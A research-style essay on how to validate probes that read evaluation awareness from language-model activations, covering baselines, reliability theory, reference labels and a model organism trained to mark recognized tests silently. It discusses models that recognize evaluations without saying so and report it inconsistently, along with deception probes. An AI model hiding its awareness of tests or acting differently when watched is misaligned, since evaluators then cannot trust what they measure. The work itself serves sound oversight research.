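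**A randomized network.** *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study that scanned a dead salmon's brain and, using the standard analyses of the time, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The equivalent test for a language model keeps the architecture, randomizes the weights and repeats the whole analysis. A simple probe on a randomized BERT model predicted the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy, though the network had learned nothing. The right baseline for a trained model is therefore the score on its randomized copy, which may be well above chance.

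**Input-only baselines.** The randomized copy does well because its activations still carry information about the words. A more direct check is to train a classifier on the text alone. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studied how models resolve conflicting instructions, the best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, which is 47 points above chance but only 17 points above what surface features could achieve.

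A baseline can also be too weak. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reported each probe's gain over a text-only classifier that used weighted word counts. For the two largest models, this classifier scored below 0.5, so the gain looked bigger than it would have over random guessing.

### Floors and ceilings

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the input-only comparison into a scale. The floor is the score that a stated set of simple inputs can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score achievable from the full input. Garg calls the distance between them the headroom, and asks what share of it the probe recovers:

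U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose that a classifier using word counts alone had an AUROC of 0.90 on the auditor's labelled transcripts, and take 1 as the ceiling. The auditor's probe, at 0.96, would recover (0.96 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 60% of the headroom. Measured from chance, the same calculation would give 92%. (Garg works with accuracy and explained variance, but the arithmetic is the same.)

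Garg applied this to four well-known probing studies, with mixed results. One had claimed that a model trained on moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board. Players flip each other's discs, so the final colour of a square can differ from the colour first placed there. A floor that used only who placed each disc and ignored flips had an accuracy of 0.80, while the published linear probe had 0.74, so U was −0.30. But when researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, a linear probe reached 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. A probe that fails to beat the floor therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information, since a probe that uses different labels may find it.

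Another study used probes to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. The probes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, and a classifier using short sequences from the conversation's text had 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores can't show whether the model represents them internally. Evaluation-awareness datasets may have the same problem whenever their test prompts are obviously tests.

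Truth probes did much better than a text-only classifier when researchers trained them on one kind of statement and tested them on another. After training on comparisons of numbers, the text-only classifier was at chance on Spanish–English translations (0.49), while the published probes reached 0.97. This suggests that researchers can lower the floor, meaning the text-only classifier's score, by testing the probe on material where the wording that predicted the answer in training no longer does.

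The floor and ceiling also help to interpret a drop in a probe's performance on a new population. In a controlled experiment where Garg could calculate both exactly, the variance a probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered nearly the same share of the gap between floor and ceiling (0.78 before and 0.82 after). The drop in explained variance therefore didn't show that the representation had become worse.

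With real language models, the ceiling is usually unknown. Garg set it to 1 for the four published studies, which can only make U too low. However, a floor from too weak a text classifier would make U too high. We also can't tell from a high U which information beyond the floor the probe uses. If the floor omits the nuisance, T + αN can do as well as T.

### Positive controls and interventions

When a probe finds little or nothing, the auditor needs to know whether it would have found the concept had it been there. The auditor can check this with a positive control, a case in which someone has arranged for the concept to be present. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides one, a model built to recognize tests without saying so. The researchers tested ten probes on it, six made from labelled reasoning traces and four from contrasting prompts, and the best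 median AUROC was only 0.661. If probes like these rarely detect test awareness in another model, that is weak evidence that the model is unaware of being tested. The result may somewhat understate how well such probes can work, because the researchers built them on the base model and applied them to the modified one.

Controls are more informative when they vary in strength. An auditor could prepare some transcripts whose system prompt announces a test, others with strong hints, and others with a single faint hint. If the probe responds only to the announcement, it may miss subtler cases. The auditor should also include ordinary conversations that use the same words, such as a student asking how to revise for a test, because otherwise a probe that only detects vocabulary could pass.

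A positive control can also expose a measurement that cannot give a positive result. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how much of various directions lay within a "moral subspace" spanned by three directions associated with moral content. At the token just before OLMo-3's reply, directions known to be moral scored 0.40 to 0.47, but the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557, so a moral direction would not have stood out. The activations at that token vary along only about 15 dimensions, so a random direction overlaps with almost any other direction. Without the positive control, a low score would have looked like evidence that a direction was not moral.

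The random comparison can fail in other ways. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounted for 59% of the variance in activations. Random directions drawn to match that variance nearly all pointed along it, and their 95th percentile was 0.92. Rescaling each dimension to equal variance largely fixed this. These examples come from one research programme with small samples, and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The auditor's definition also reads activations just before the reply, which makes a positive control at that exact token worthwhile. (The failure affects this particular test, and Reblitz-Richardson found that other readings at the same token still worked.)

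The remaining check is to change the activations along the probe's direction and see how the output changes. Barez and colleagues emphasize that a probe can be highly accurate even when its direction is causally irrelevant, and describe such interventions as a way to validate the directions that probing finds. Interventions need random controls, just as probe scores do. Reblitz-Richardson found that pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along a "harmfulness" direction flipped 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal, but the effect did not hold up in a later run that compared this direction with 20 random directions of the same size. In that run, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while random ones (at their 95th percentile) flipped 61% or 83% of the replies that had been close to the boundary, depending on the size of the push.

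Even a successful intervention doesn't separate the concept from the nuisance, because pushing along the direction for T + αN changes both. The result also applies only to the direction tested. The three probing methods in *How Language Models Choose Sides* separated the same two classes using geometrically distinct directions, so an effect for one direction would not validate the others.

A more direct check on the mixture is to run each probe on several concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) did this with labelled text. A probe for scientific subject matter, for example, should do well on subject matter and no better than chance on sentiment. The probes passed, but as with edits, the result covers only the concepts included in the test.

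### Validity for the text and validity for the model

A probe could pass all of Klein's tests and still not measure what the auditor wants to count. Klein's measures concern what a score tracks in the text, which Klein distinguishes from what the model computes with that information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same gap as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Its example is researchers who report that a concept is linearly decodable as evidence that the network computes it.

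This objection is correct for the auditor's definition. A competent reader can check whether a review praises the service, but can't check whether the model judges a conversation to be a test.

The difference also changes how to interpret a failed edit. Suppose the auditor rewrites an ordinary homework question as multiple choice and the probe's score rises. This would count against the probe if the concept were a property of the text, but the new format may have led the model to represent the question as a test, in which case the score should rise. The same may be true of the deployment prompts in benchmark format that a standard probe labelled as tests. An unchanged score is reassuring only if the model's representation also stayed the same.

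Editing the text can show that a probe depends on formatting, but not whether the dependence is an error of the probe or of the model. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to estimate the share of transcripts that look like tests. When counting active judgements, though, the most useful cases are those where the text and the model's judgement disagree, such as an obvious test that the model treats as ordinary use, because a probe that merely follows the text will get them wrong. Finding these cases requires labels for the model's judgement that don't come from the transcript's origin or from the probe itself.

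## Checking that the probe gives consistent readings

Two researchers who follow the same description of a probe will usually build different probes, because the description leaves many choices open. One might tell the model "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in the training prompts, and the other "This task is part of a benchmark". They might also read different layers. Reliability is how much the reading stays the same when incidental choices like these change.

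A choice is incidental if the definition of what to count doesn't specify it. The auditor's definition specifies the token (the last one before the final reply), so a probe applied at another token would measure something else. The choice of training prompts, the choice of layer and many details of the code are incidental.

### Choices that can change a reading

A different sample of training examples can produce a different direction even if the probe remains accurate. Said, Oguntade and colleagues built sentiment directions from pairs of messages on the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed, in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026). They repeatedly split the topics in half, computed a direction from each half and measured the cosine between the two directions. With last-token activations, the average cosine across four models was 0.74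 to 0.87 for English but only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. Classifiers at the same layers still predicted sentiment better than chance. In one model, the Yoruba directions had an average cosine of 0.10 while the classifier was right 62.5% of the time. Each half had only about 30 pairs, so directions from larger samples would probably agree more closely.

The wording of the contrasting prompts often matters more. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, each with one system prompt that asked for honesty and one that asked for dishonesty. They varied four choices, calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each explained, and repeated the analysis on a larger model.

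| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The share for layers is small partly because of the range tested, which was only three layers on Gemma. The choice of layer can matter a lot across a whole network, since some layers in Heidari and colleagues' models did worse than chance.

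Random seeds, which control choices such as how a program splits the data, usually have less effect on linear probes. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, trained probes with three seeds on each of seven models, and the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0 to 0.064. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which probed whether a model's answer is correct, reports a standard deviation in AUROC below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. But the standard deviation was about 0.20 for two models when the probe was applied to a different dataset, which is how an auditor usually has to use it.

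For sparse autoencoders, the seed matters much more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders differing only in their seed shared about 30% of their features, in one case with 131,000 features each. This may be less serious than the figure suggests, because Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the recurring features carry most of the useful signal. An auditor who relies on a single "test" feature should still check that a similar one appears under another seed.

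Some details that affect a probe's readings rarely appear in papers. For example, Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that reading activations at a fixed position often captured padding or an end-of-sequence token, so they had to choose a suitable position for each model.

### Generalizability theory

An auditor who varied these choices one at a time would miss cases where a choice affects some models more than others. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological tests, deals with several choices at once by splitting the variance of a score between the thing measured and the choices made in measuring it.

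Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, use a clinical exam to explain the theory. A student's mark depends on the student, the examiner, the person playing the patient and the medical case. The last three are called *facets*. The student's *universe score* is the average mark they would get across all acceptable versions of the exam. In a probe study that compares models, the model takes the student's place, and the prompts and test items are facets.

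A facet can affect scores in two ways. Suppose one prompt pair gives model A an AUROC of 0.70 and model B 0.75. If a second pair gives them 0.80 and 0.85, it raises both scores equally and B is still ahead. If the second pair gives them 0.85 and 0.80, the order reverses. Variance from this second kind of effect is called an interaction between model and prompt, and it is what makes a ranking of models unreliable.

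To separate these effects, researchers score every model with every prompt pair on every batch of items, and then estimate the variance components by analysis of variance. The generalizability coefficient is the variance between models divided by that same variance plus all the variance that could change their order:

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

σ²_m is the variance between models' universe scores, σ²_mp is the variance from the interaction between model and prompt, σ²_mi is the variance from the interaction between model and item, and σ²_res is the residual variance. The study averages over k prompt pairs and n batches of items. A coefficient of 1 means another set of prompts and items would rank the models identically, and 0.80 is a conventional target.

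Suppose the four components are 4, 12, 1 and 3. With one prompt pair and one batch, the coefficient is 4/20 = 0.20. Using 100 batches raises it only to 0.25, because adding batches doesn't reduce the prompt-pair component of 12. Using ten prompt pairs and one batch raises it to 0.62.

The coefficient measures how reliably the probe ranks models. A second coefficient, Φ, measures how reliable the scores themselves are, and its denominator also includes the variance from prompts and items that shift every model's score equally. These shared shifts count as error for an auditor who wants one model's rate, because they change that model's score.

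### Thirty-six prompt pairs on the same models

Valentin Noël applied this theory to evaluation-awareness probes in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, a preprint from August 2026. Noël wrote six prompts telling a model that it was being tested and six telling it that it was in ordinary use, all with the same task text, and combined them into 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël computed a direction by difference of means and scored it on 400 other prompts labelled as test or deployment. The score was the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the layer where that distance was largest.

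The following results are for four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three rows use the same test prompt, about a monitored trial, and differ only in the deployment prompt.

| Deployment prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
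| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Someone who used only the first prompt would conclude that larger models distinguish tests better, while the third prompt alone would suggest the opposite. Noël picked these rows to illustrate the disagreement, but both results are common. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

A correlation over four models is weak evidence of a trend, and even 0.94 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Noël therefore computed each prompt pair's slope separately on two halves of the 400 scoring prompts. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples. So the slopes aren't mainly noise from the choice of scoring prompts, though the test can't show whether they would hold for other models.

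The directions also differed between prompt pairs. Two directions built from the same prompt pair on different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. The first cosine is so high partly because both sides of each contrast contain the same task text, so subtracting them cancels most of its effect. In a published set of prompts whose items vary more, a direction from a single item had a cosine of 0.14 with the direction from the full set.

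Only 0.8% of the variance in scores was due to the model. The generalizability coefficient was 0.018 for a study with one prompt pair, and more items could raise it to 0.021 at most. By the formula above, this limit implies that the variance from the interaction between model and prompt was about 47 times the variance between models. With more prompt pairs, the coefficient could approach 0.541, which is still below 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine prompt pairs would reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest.

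In a separate analysis, Noël wrote 12 versions of the code that all fit a published description of the method. They differed in details such as which layers to include, whether to drop whitespace tokens and how to encode line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. At one point during the project, a change in line-break encoding reversed the sign of a headline result.

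These results may not generalize, because the main coefficients come from four small models in one family and the comparison of directions comes from ten models. When Noël repeated the analysis on two other model families, prompts still mattered more than models, but in one family the model's share reached 13.1% and the coefficient reached 0.263. Coefficients estimated from so few models are also very imprecise. For example, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which compared safety scores for five models, reports a coefficient of 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

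The coefficient is also a ratio, so it can be low because the measurement is poor or because the models hardly differ. If all four Qwen models distinguish tests equally well, no measurement could rank them reliably. The 7B model's scores are more useful than the coefficient to someone auditing a single model. Changing the deployment prompt moved its best AUROC from 0.63 to 0.72.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five ways of asking models about outcomes such as shutdown and found similar dependence outside probing. In the five models with enough usable answers, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on how Hung asked. Hung estimated that a coefficient of 0.80 would require about 38 ways of asking.

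### Two studies of model size

Noël's results bear on a disagreement about whether evaluation awareness grows with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) probed 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that scores rose with size. Its main analysis left out Qwen because Qwen's pattern was anomalous. The paper linked this anomaly to reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including Qwen. The best AUROC rose and fell irregularly across six sizes of Qwen2.5, and in Gemma 2 it declined from 0.756 at 2B to 0.586 at 27B.

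Noël attributes the conflict to the choice of prompts, since both published correlations fall within the range from the 36 pairs. This is weak evidence because that range, −0.99 to +0.94, includes almost any correlation. Both studies describe a contrastive set of 203 entries, probably the same one. If so, the wording of the prompts can't explain why they disagree. Differences in code might explain it, and so might the models, since the studies tested different generations of Gemma and Llama. Still, the correlation varied so much across the 36 pairs that neither trend can safely be attributed to the models until someone has repeated it with other prompts.

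Noël's reanalysis of the two studies' published files is more informative. Picking the best of many layers inflates a score even when a direction carries no information. After Noël subtracted an estimate of this inflation, the only correction he could apply, the correlation between score and model size in Chaudhary and colleagues' study fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Manek also reported that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. But when Noël resampled the items, the best layer for a single model typically varied across 26% of the network, and in one case across 83%, so the data can't establish such a shift.

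### From scores to rates

All of this concerns AUROC, but the auditor wants a rate. The raw detection rate also depends on the threshold, so it can differ between probes that imply the same true rate. For example, a probe with a specificity of 0.95 that flags 8% of transcripts and one with a specificity of 0.90 that flags 13% may both imply a true rate of about 4%, because more of the second probe's flags are false.

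The auditor should therefore solve the detection-rate equation for π with each probe's own sensitivity and specificity, then compare the resulting corrected rates. If those error rates were exactly right for the target transcripts, every probe with J above 0 would give the same corrected rate apart from sampling error, however different the probes' directions were. If the corrected rates differ by more than sampling error can explain, at least one probe's error rates don't apply to these transcripts.

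To find out how large the disagreement is, the auditor repeats the whole estimate with several independently built probes. Each needs its own training prompts, layer, threshold and error rates. Suppose that five such probes give corrected rates of 2%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 10%. The mean is 5%, and the between-probe variance is

s²_b = (3² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 5²) / 4 = 10

so the standard deviation is about 3.2 percentage points. One of the probes gives the true rate of 4% and another gives 10%, and an auditor who had built only one would have no way of knowing which kind it was.

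This variance has to be added to the sampling variance. If all the probes use the same transcripts and the same labelled cases, they share some sampling error, with variance s²_s. The total variance is then

- s²_b + s²_s for a rate from one probe
- s²_b/m + s²_s for the average of m probes

With a shared standard error of 1 point, the total standard error is √(10 + 1) = 3.3 points for one probe and √(10/5 + 1) = 1.7 points for the average of five. The spread between probes already includes the sampling error that differs from probe to probe, so adding that error again would count it twice. More transcripts and labelled cases reduce the shared variance, s²_s, but barely change the between-probe variance, s²_b, just as more items barely improved Noël's coefficient.

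Five probes give only a rough estimate of the spread. If corrected rates follow a bell curve across possible probes, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 1.9 to 9.1 points. The interval for the mean is wide, running from 1.1% to 8.9% even when we ignore shared sampling error. Using only one of these probes would not have reduced this uncertainty, and the report would not have shown it.

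Comparing two models can be easier than estimating either model's rate. If the same five recipes give a second model rates of 4%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 12%, its rate is 2 points higher than the first model's under every recipe, so the difference is clear even though the rates themselves aren't. The auditor has to check this recipe by recipe, because Noël's prompts often changed the order of the models.

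### Which probes belong in the set

Rebuilding the same probe with five seeds would mostly show how much its readings depend on the seed. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly points out that having one language model grade the same responses repeatedly doesn't reveal how much the scores depend on the wording of its instructions. Researchers need to vary that wording. The same applies to the question someone chooses for an activation oracle, and to the instructions for the grader that reads descriptions from a natural language autoencoder.

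For contrastive probes, the auditor should vary both sides of the contrast. In Noël's study, 40% of the variance in directions was specific to the test prompt and 32% to the deployment prompt, so five probes that share a test prompt would understate how much the directions vary.

Not every prompt that mentions a test belongs in the set. Natarajan and colleagues' default honesty prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of lies from the MASK benchmark, while prompts about lying under pressure gave 0.697. They conclude that there are several kinds of deception and that different prompts detect different kinds. The same could be true of Noël's deployment prompts, since a private chat differs from an agent's task in more than the absence of a test. When probes disagree because they measure different concepts, their average rate doesn't measure how often the model represents any one of those concepts.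 Tavakol and Brennan leave the investigator to justify which variations count as acceptable versions of the measurement. The auditor should make that justification before seeing the rates, and then report the rate from every probe in the set.

### Probes that are wrong together

Averaging only reduces errors that differ between probes. Suppose the five corrected rates had been 7.8%, 7.9%, 8.0%, 8.1% and 8.2%. The standard deviation would be under 0.2 percentage points, and every estimate would be about twice the true rate. This could happen if all five probes responded to multiple-choice formatting and that formatting was more common in the target transcripts than in the calibration sample.

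Among their Yoruba directions, Said and colleagues found an extreme example of a probe consistently measuring the wrong thing. At one layer of AfroLlama, directions from separate halves of the topics had an average cosine of 0.943, which would normally be an excellent result. But the sentiment direction there had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length.

Separately built probes can share this kind of error because, as Klein found, probes rely on a nuisance whenever it correlates with the concept in their training data. Different teams often use similar data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight published probes and found that they differed mainly in the content of their training data. One was nearly a copy of an earlier design, with "dishonest" in place of "untruthful" in the instructions. In work on evaluation awareness, Singh and Chaudhary used the same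 contrastive set as Chaudhary and colleagues, so agreement between their probes would be weaker evidence than agreement between probes built from unrelated prompts.

Shared test data can hide the problem. Noël's 36 directions and both studies of model size used the same 400 scoring prompts. The test prompts in this set are mostly multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993.

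## Finding reference labels for what a model represents

Measuring a probe's sensitivity and specificity requires a calibration sample in which each case has a reference label saying whether the model represents the concept. Researchers can then count how often the probe's output differs from the label. A laboratory can often check a quick blood test against a culture or a biopsy, but no comparable procedure reveals whether a model represents a conversation as an evaluation.

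Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider the lack of trustworthy labels the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception. They take a pragmatic view of belief, on which a model believes something to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the model will do. A label then has to be inferred from the model's behaviour across related situations, and a single transcript rarely gives enough evidence. They also allow that there may be no fact about which of two similar beliefs a system has. It helps that the auditor only has to distinguish a test from ordinary use, but a few of the 1,000 transcripts may still have no correct label.

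In practice, researchers label cases by something they can observe, and every such label is wrong some of the time.

### Where the input came from

The easiest method labels benchmark items as positive and real conversations as negative. These labels are wrong whenever the model misjudges its situation. All of the auditor's 1,000 transcripts come from a test, so this method would label all of them positive. The probe flags 80 of them, so its sensitivity would appear to be 0.08 instead of 0.80. Calibration samples usually contain more obvious tests, so the error is rarely this large.

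Real conversations are imperfect negatives too. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a language model judge searched the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B for remarks that someone might be evaluating it. The judge found them in 9.5% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats, compared with 0% of questions from the benchmark MMLU and 2.5% of those from TruthfulQA. One reason may be that some WildChat users were trying to break the model's safeguards. Remarks that a prompt looked like a test question were less common in WildChat (7.5%) than in MMLU (34.5%) or TruthfulQA (43.0%).

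Some apparent false positives may therefore be correct readings of what the model represents. For example, the probe in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* gave test-like scores to some mathematics questions from real users that resembled benchmark problems.

### What the model says, and what it answers when asked

A model's own remarks are more direct evidence. To count them, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to scan transcripts for mentions of testing, and people review the ones it flags (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

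A model can mention that it may be in a test without representing its situation as one. Souly and colleagues observed that models often raised the possibility of a test, carried on with the task, and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Labels based on mentions probably err more often by missing cases where the model represents its situation as a test but doesn't write so. Evaluators can also miss mentions if they can't see the model's reasoning. AISI saw no mentions of testing from GPT-5, but it had no access to that model's reasoning.

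Treating silent cases as negative makes the probe's specificity look too low, because each silent case the probe correctly flags counts as a false positive. The effect on sensitivity depends on whether the probe detects the same cases that show up in the model's output. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an analogous example, in which the reference test detects only half of all infections but produces no false positives. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80%, and one patient in five is infected. If the two tests miss infections independently, the new test's sensitivity still appears to be 80%, but its specificity appears to be 82.2% (the other figures imply a true value of 90%). If the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test's sensitivity appears to be 96%.

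Such a correlation is likely for evaluation awareness, because a blatant test may produce both a remark and a strong signal in the activations. Smith and colleagues raise the same problem with labelling deception from a model's written reasoning. Researchers can't use these labels to tell a general deception detector from one that only works when the model states its intentions.

The alternative is to ask the model. In one of AISI's methods, the evaluator loads a finished interaction into the model's context and asks whether it was an evaluation. In another, the evaluator shows the model two conversations and asks which was the evaluation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives AISI's results for three models.

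| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognized a single interaction as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked the evaluation out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Someone who labelled transcripts by mentions would conclude that awareness fell by about four-fifths between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while labelling them by answers would lead them to conclude that it more than tripled. Anthropic interprets this to mean that Opus 4.6 is good at recognizing evaluations but not consistently forthright about it.

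The answers may exaggerate the change, however. A model can answer "evaluation" more often because it distinguishes tests better or because it has become readier to give that answer. Readiness doesn't help when the model has to choose between two conversations, and the improvement on that task was much smaller, from 72% to 80%. If we assume bell curves of equal width, and that both questions draw on the same ability, this improvement alone would have raised the 12.5% to only about 22%. The rest would come from a greater readiness to answer "evaluation". AISI's summary doesn't include how often each model called a real deployment an evaluation, which would help separate the two explanations. In the earlier tests that Souly and colleagues report, models gave that answer about as often for real coding sessions as for simulated versions of the same tasks.

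Asking the model also changes its input, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* points out that a question about testing may itself create the awareness it is meant to measure. An answer of "evaluation" is then weak evidence that the model had made this judgement before its final reply, as the auditor's definition requires. A model might also answer untruthfully, so these labels can err in both directions, though for an ordinary model the question seems more likely to produce false positives than false negatives.

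Mention rates depend heavily on the test. Apollo Research, a separate evaluator, saw high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6. Even within AISI's tests, the rate depends on what counts as one interaction. The model running the test could rewind the conversation and retry when the tested model showed suspicion, so Souly and colleagues found fewer mentions in the final attempt than across all attempts.

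### Putting the model into a known state

Researchers can try to control what a model judges instead of finding it out. They tell the model that it is being evaluated, or that it is talking to a real user, and label the case to match. The label is wrong if the model doesn't accept what it is told.

Smith and colleagues show how hard it is to know. One prompt from MASK, the honesty benchmark that Heidari and colleagues used, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked four models whether they would be likely to meet such system prompts in deployment, the newer and larger ones found most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real developers. (The question itself may have made them more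 suspicious.)

Other instructions do seem to change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. One instruction can therefore produce a belief and a similar one only a performance, yet both would get the same label.

Instructed cases also contain a sentence announcing the situation, which a probe could detect instead of the judgement.

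Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of relying on the sentence. But the check is circular if that direction is the probe's own direction, v. When v has length one, adding c·v to an activation raises its projection onto v by exactly c, whether or not the model's judgement changes. A different direction helps only to the extent that it doesn't overlap with v, and someone still has to show that adding it changed the judgement.

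Training gives more control. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned 24 models to judge addition problems correctly when the prompt named Alice, and as if the first digit of the sum were one higher when it named Bob. The right answer and the model's output usually match on Alice's problems, so a probe trained there could learn either, but the two differ on Bob's. Difference-of-means probes trained on Alice's easy problems predicted the right answers to Bob's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, which suggests that the models still represented the right answers when they gave Bob's.

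The construction determines what is true and what the model should output, but not what the model represents on a given problem. When a probe doesn't detect the right answer to a hard sum, the probe may have failed, or the model may never have computed the answer.

### A model trained to mark its judgements

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* tries to supply the missing label directly by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer as a marker whenever it recognizes an evaluation. The researchers generated 164,470 documents about X100, a fictional series of models that behave this way, and fine-tuned Qwen on them. The model then used the marker but also discussed in its reasoning whether to use it, so a second round of training taught it to prefer reasoning without this discussion. After that round, the marker gives a label for each prompt, and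 the model rarely mentions being evaluated.

They changed the system prompt to check that the marker tracks a judgement about evaluation. The prompt identifies the model as an X100 in every column below, and in the last three it also includes a statement about the situation.

| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
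| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

The marker almost vanished from the same multiple-choice questions when the prompt said that this was not an evaluation, so it is not just a reaction to format. The statement about deployment had much less effect. The researchers suggest that the model may not treat deployment and evaluation as mutually exclusive.

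The results also show how inaccurate instructed labels can be. If the marker is right, someone who told this model that it was in deployment and labelled the MMLU cases negative would mislabel 98% of them.

Steering also worked, but less well than prompting. Adding a direction built from 16 contrasting prompt pairs raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. Subtracting it lowered the rate from 14.8% to 0.9% on WildChat, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU.

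The researchers then tried to predict the marker from earlier activations, using methods built on the unmodified Qwen. The best place to read was just before the model began its reasoning, where the best of the ten linear probes reached a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. The best of 22 readouts from the Jacobian Lens reached 0.717, and the best readout from an activation oracle reached 0.632. Choosing the best of many readouts makes all three figures somewhat optimistic.

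Results varied widely between the four datasets behind the medians. The best linear probe reached 0.794 on WildChat but was near chance (0.512 and 0.527) on two sets designed for studying evaluation awareness. It reached 0.850 on the fourth set, BBH, but the first word of the prompt alone predicted the marker there with an AUROC of 0.973. The steering direction had changed the marker rate effectively, but it predicted the marker no better than chance, with a median of 0.485. A direction can therefore influence a behaviour without predicting well when it will occur.

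### Whether the marker is the right label

A low AUROC can come from a bad probe or from bad labels. If half of the cases are positive and label errors are unrelated to the probe's scores, a perfect probe would reach an AUROC of 0.661 when the labels are right 66% of the time. For label errors alone to explain an AUROC this low, the marker would therefore have to be wrong in about a third of cases.

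The marker may work as a reference label for some kinds of test. Across 3,176 prompts, it correlated with remarks by the original Qwen that a prompt looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but not with remarks that someone intended an evaluation (−0.09). An auditor running a safety test is mostly interested in the second kind of remark. In Agentic Misalignment, a safety test in which the model acts as an agent, the original Qwen made such remarks in 13.5% of cases. The trained model used the marker in 0.2% of cases, and in only 0.4% when the prompt told it outright that it was being evaluated. The researchers regard this kind of test as outside the range of their training data. A missing marker there is weak evidence that the model didn't recognize the test, because it may have recognized the test and failed to apply the rule.

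The second round of training may have contributed to this pattern. It used benchmark items only where the marker had appeared and WildChat conversations only where it hadn't, and it penalized the reverse. This would reward a model for using the marker on prompts that resemble benchmarks, regardless of what the model judged. The effect of the "not an evaluation" prompt shows that the marker depends on more than resemblance to benchmarks, although a model could produce that effect by applying its rule to the words of the system prompt.

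The marker is supposed to appear if recognition occurs at any point in the reasoning or the answer. A probe that reads the activations before the reasoning starts could therefore be counted as missing a judgement that the model had not yet made.

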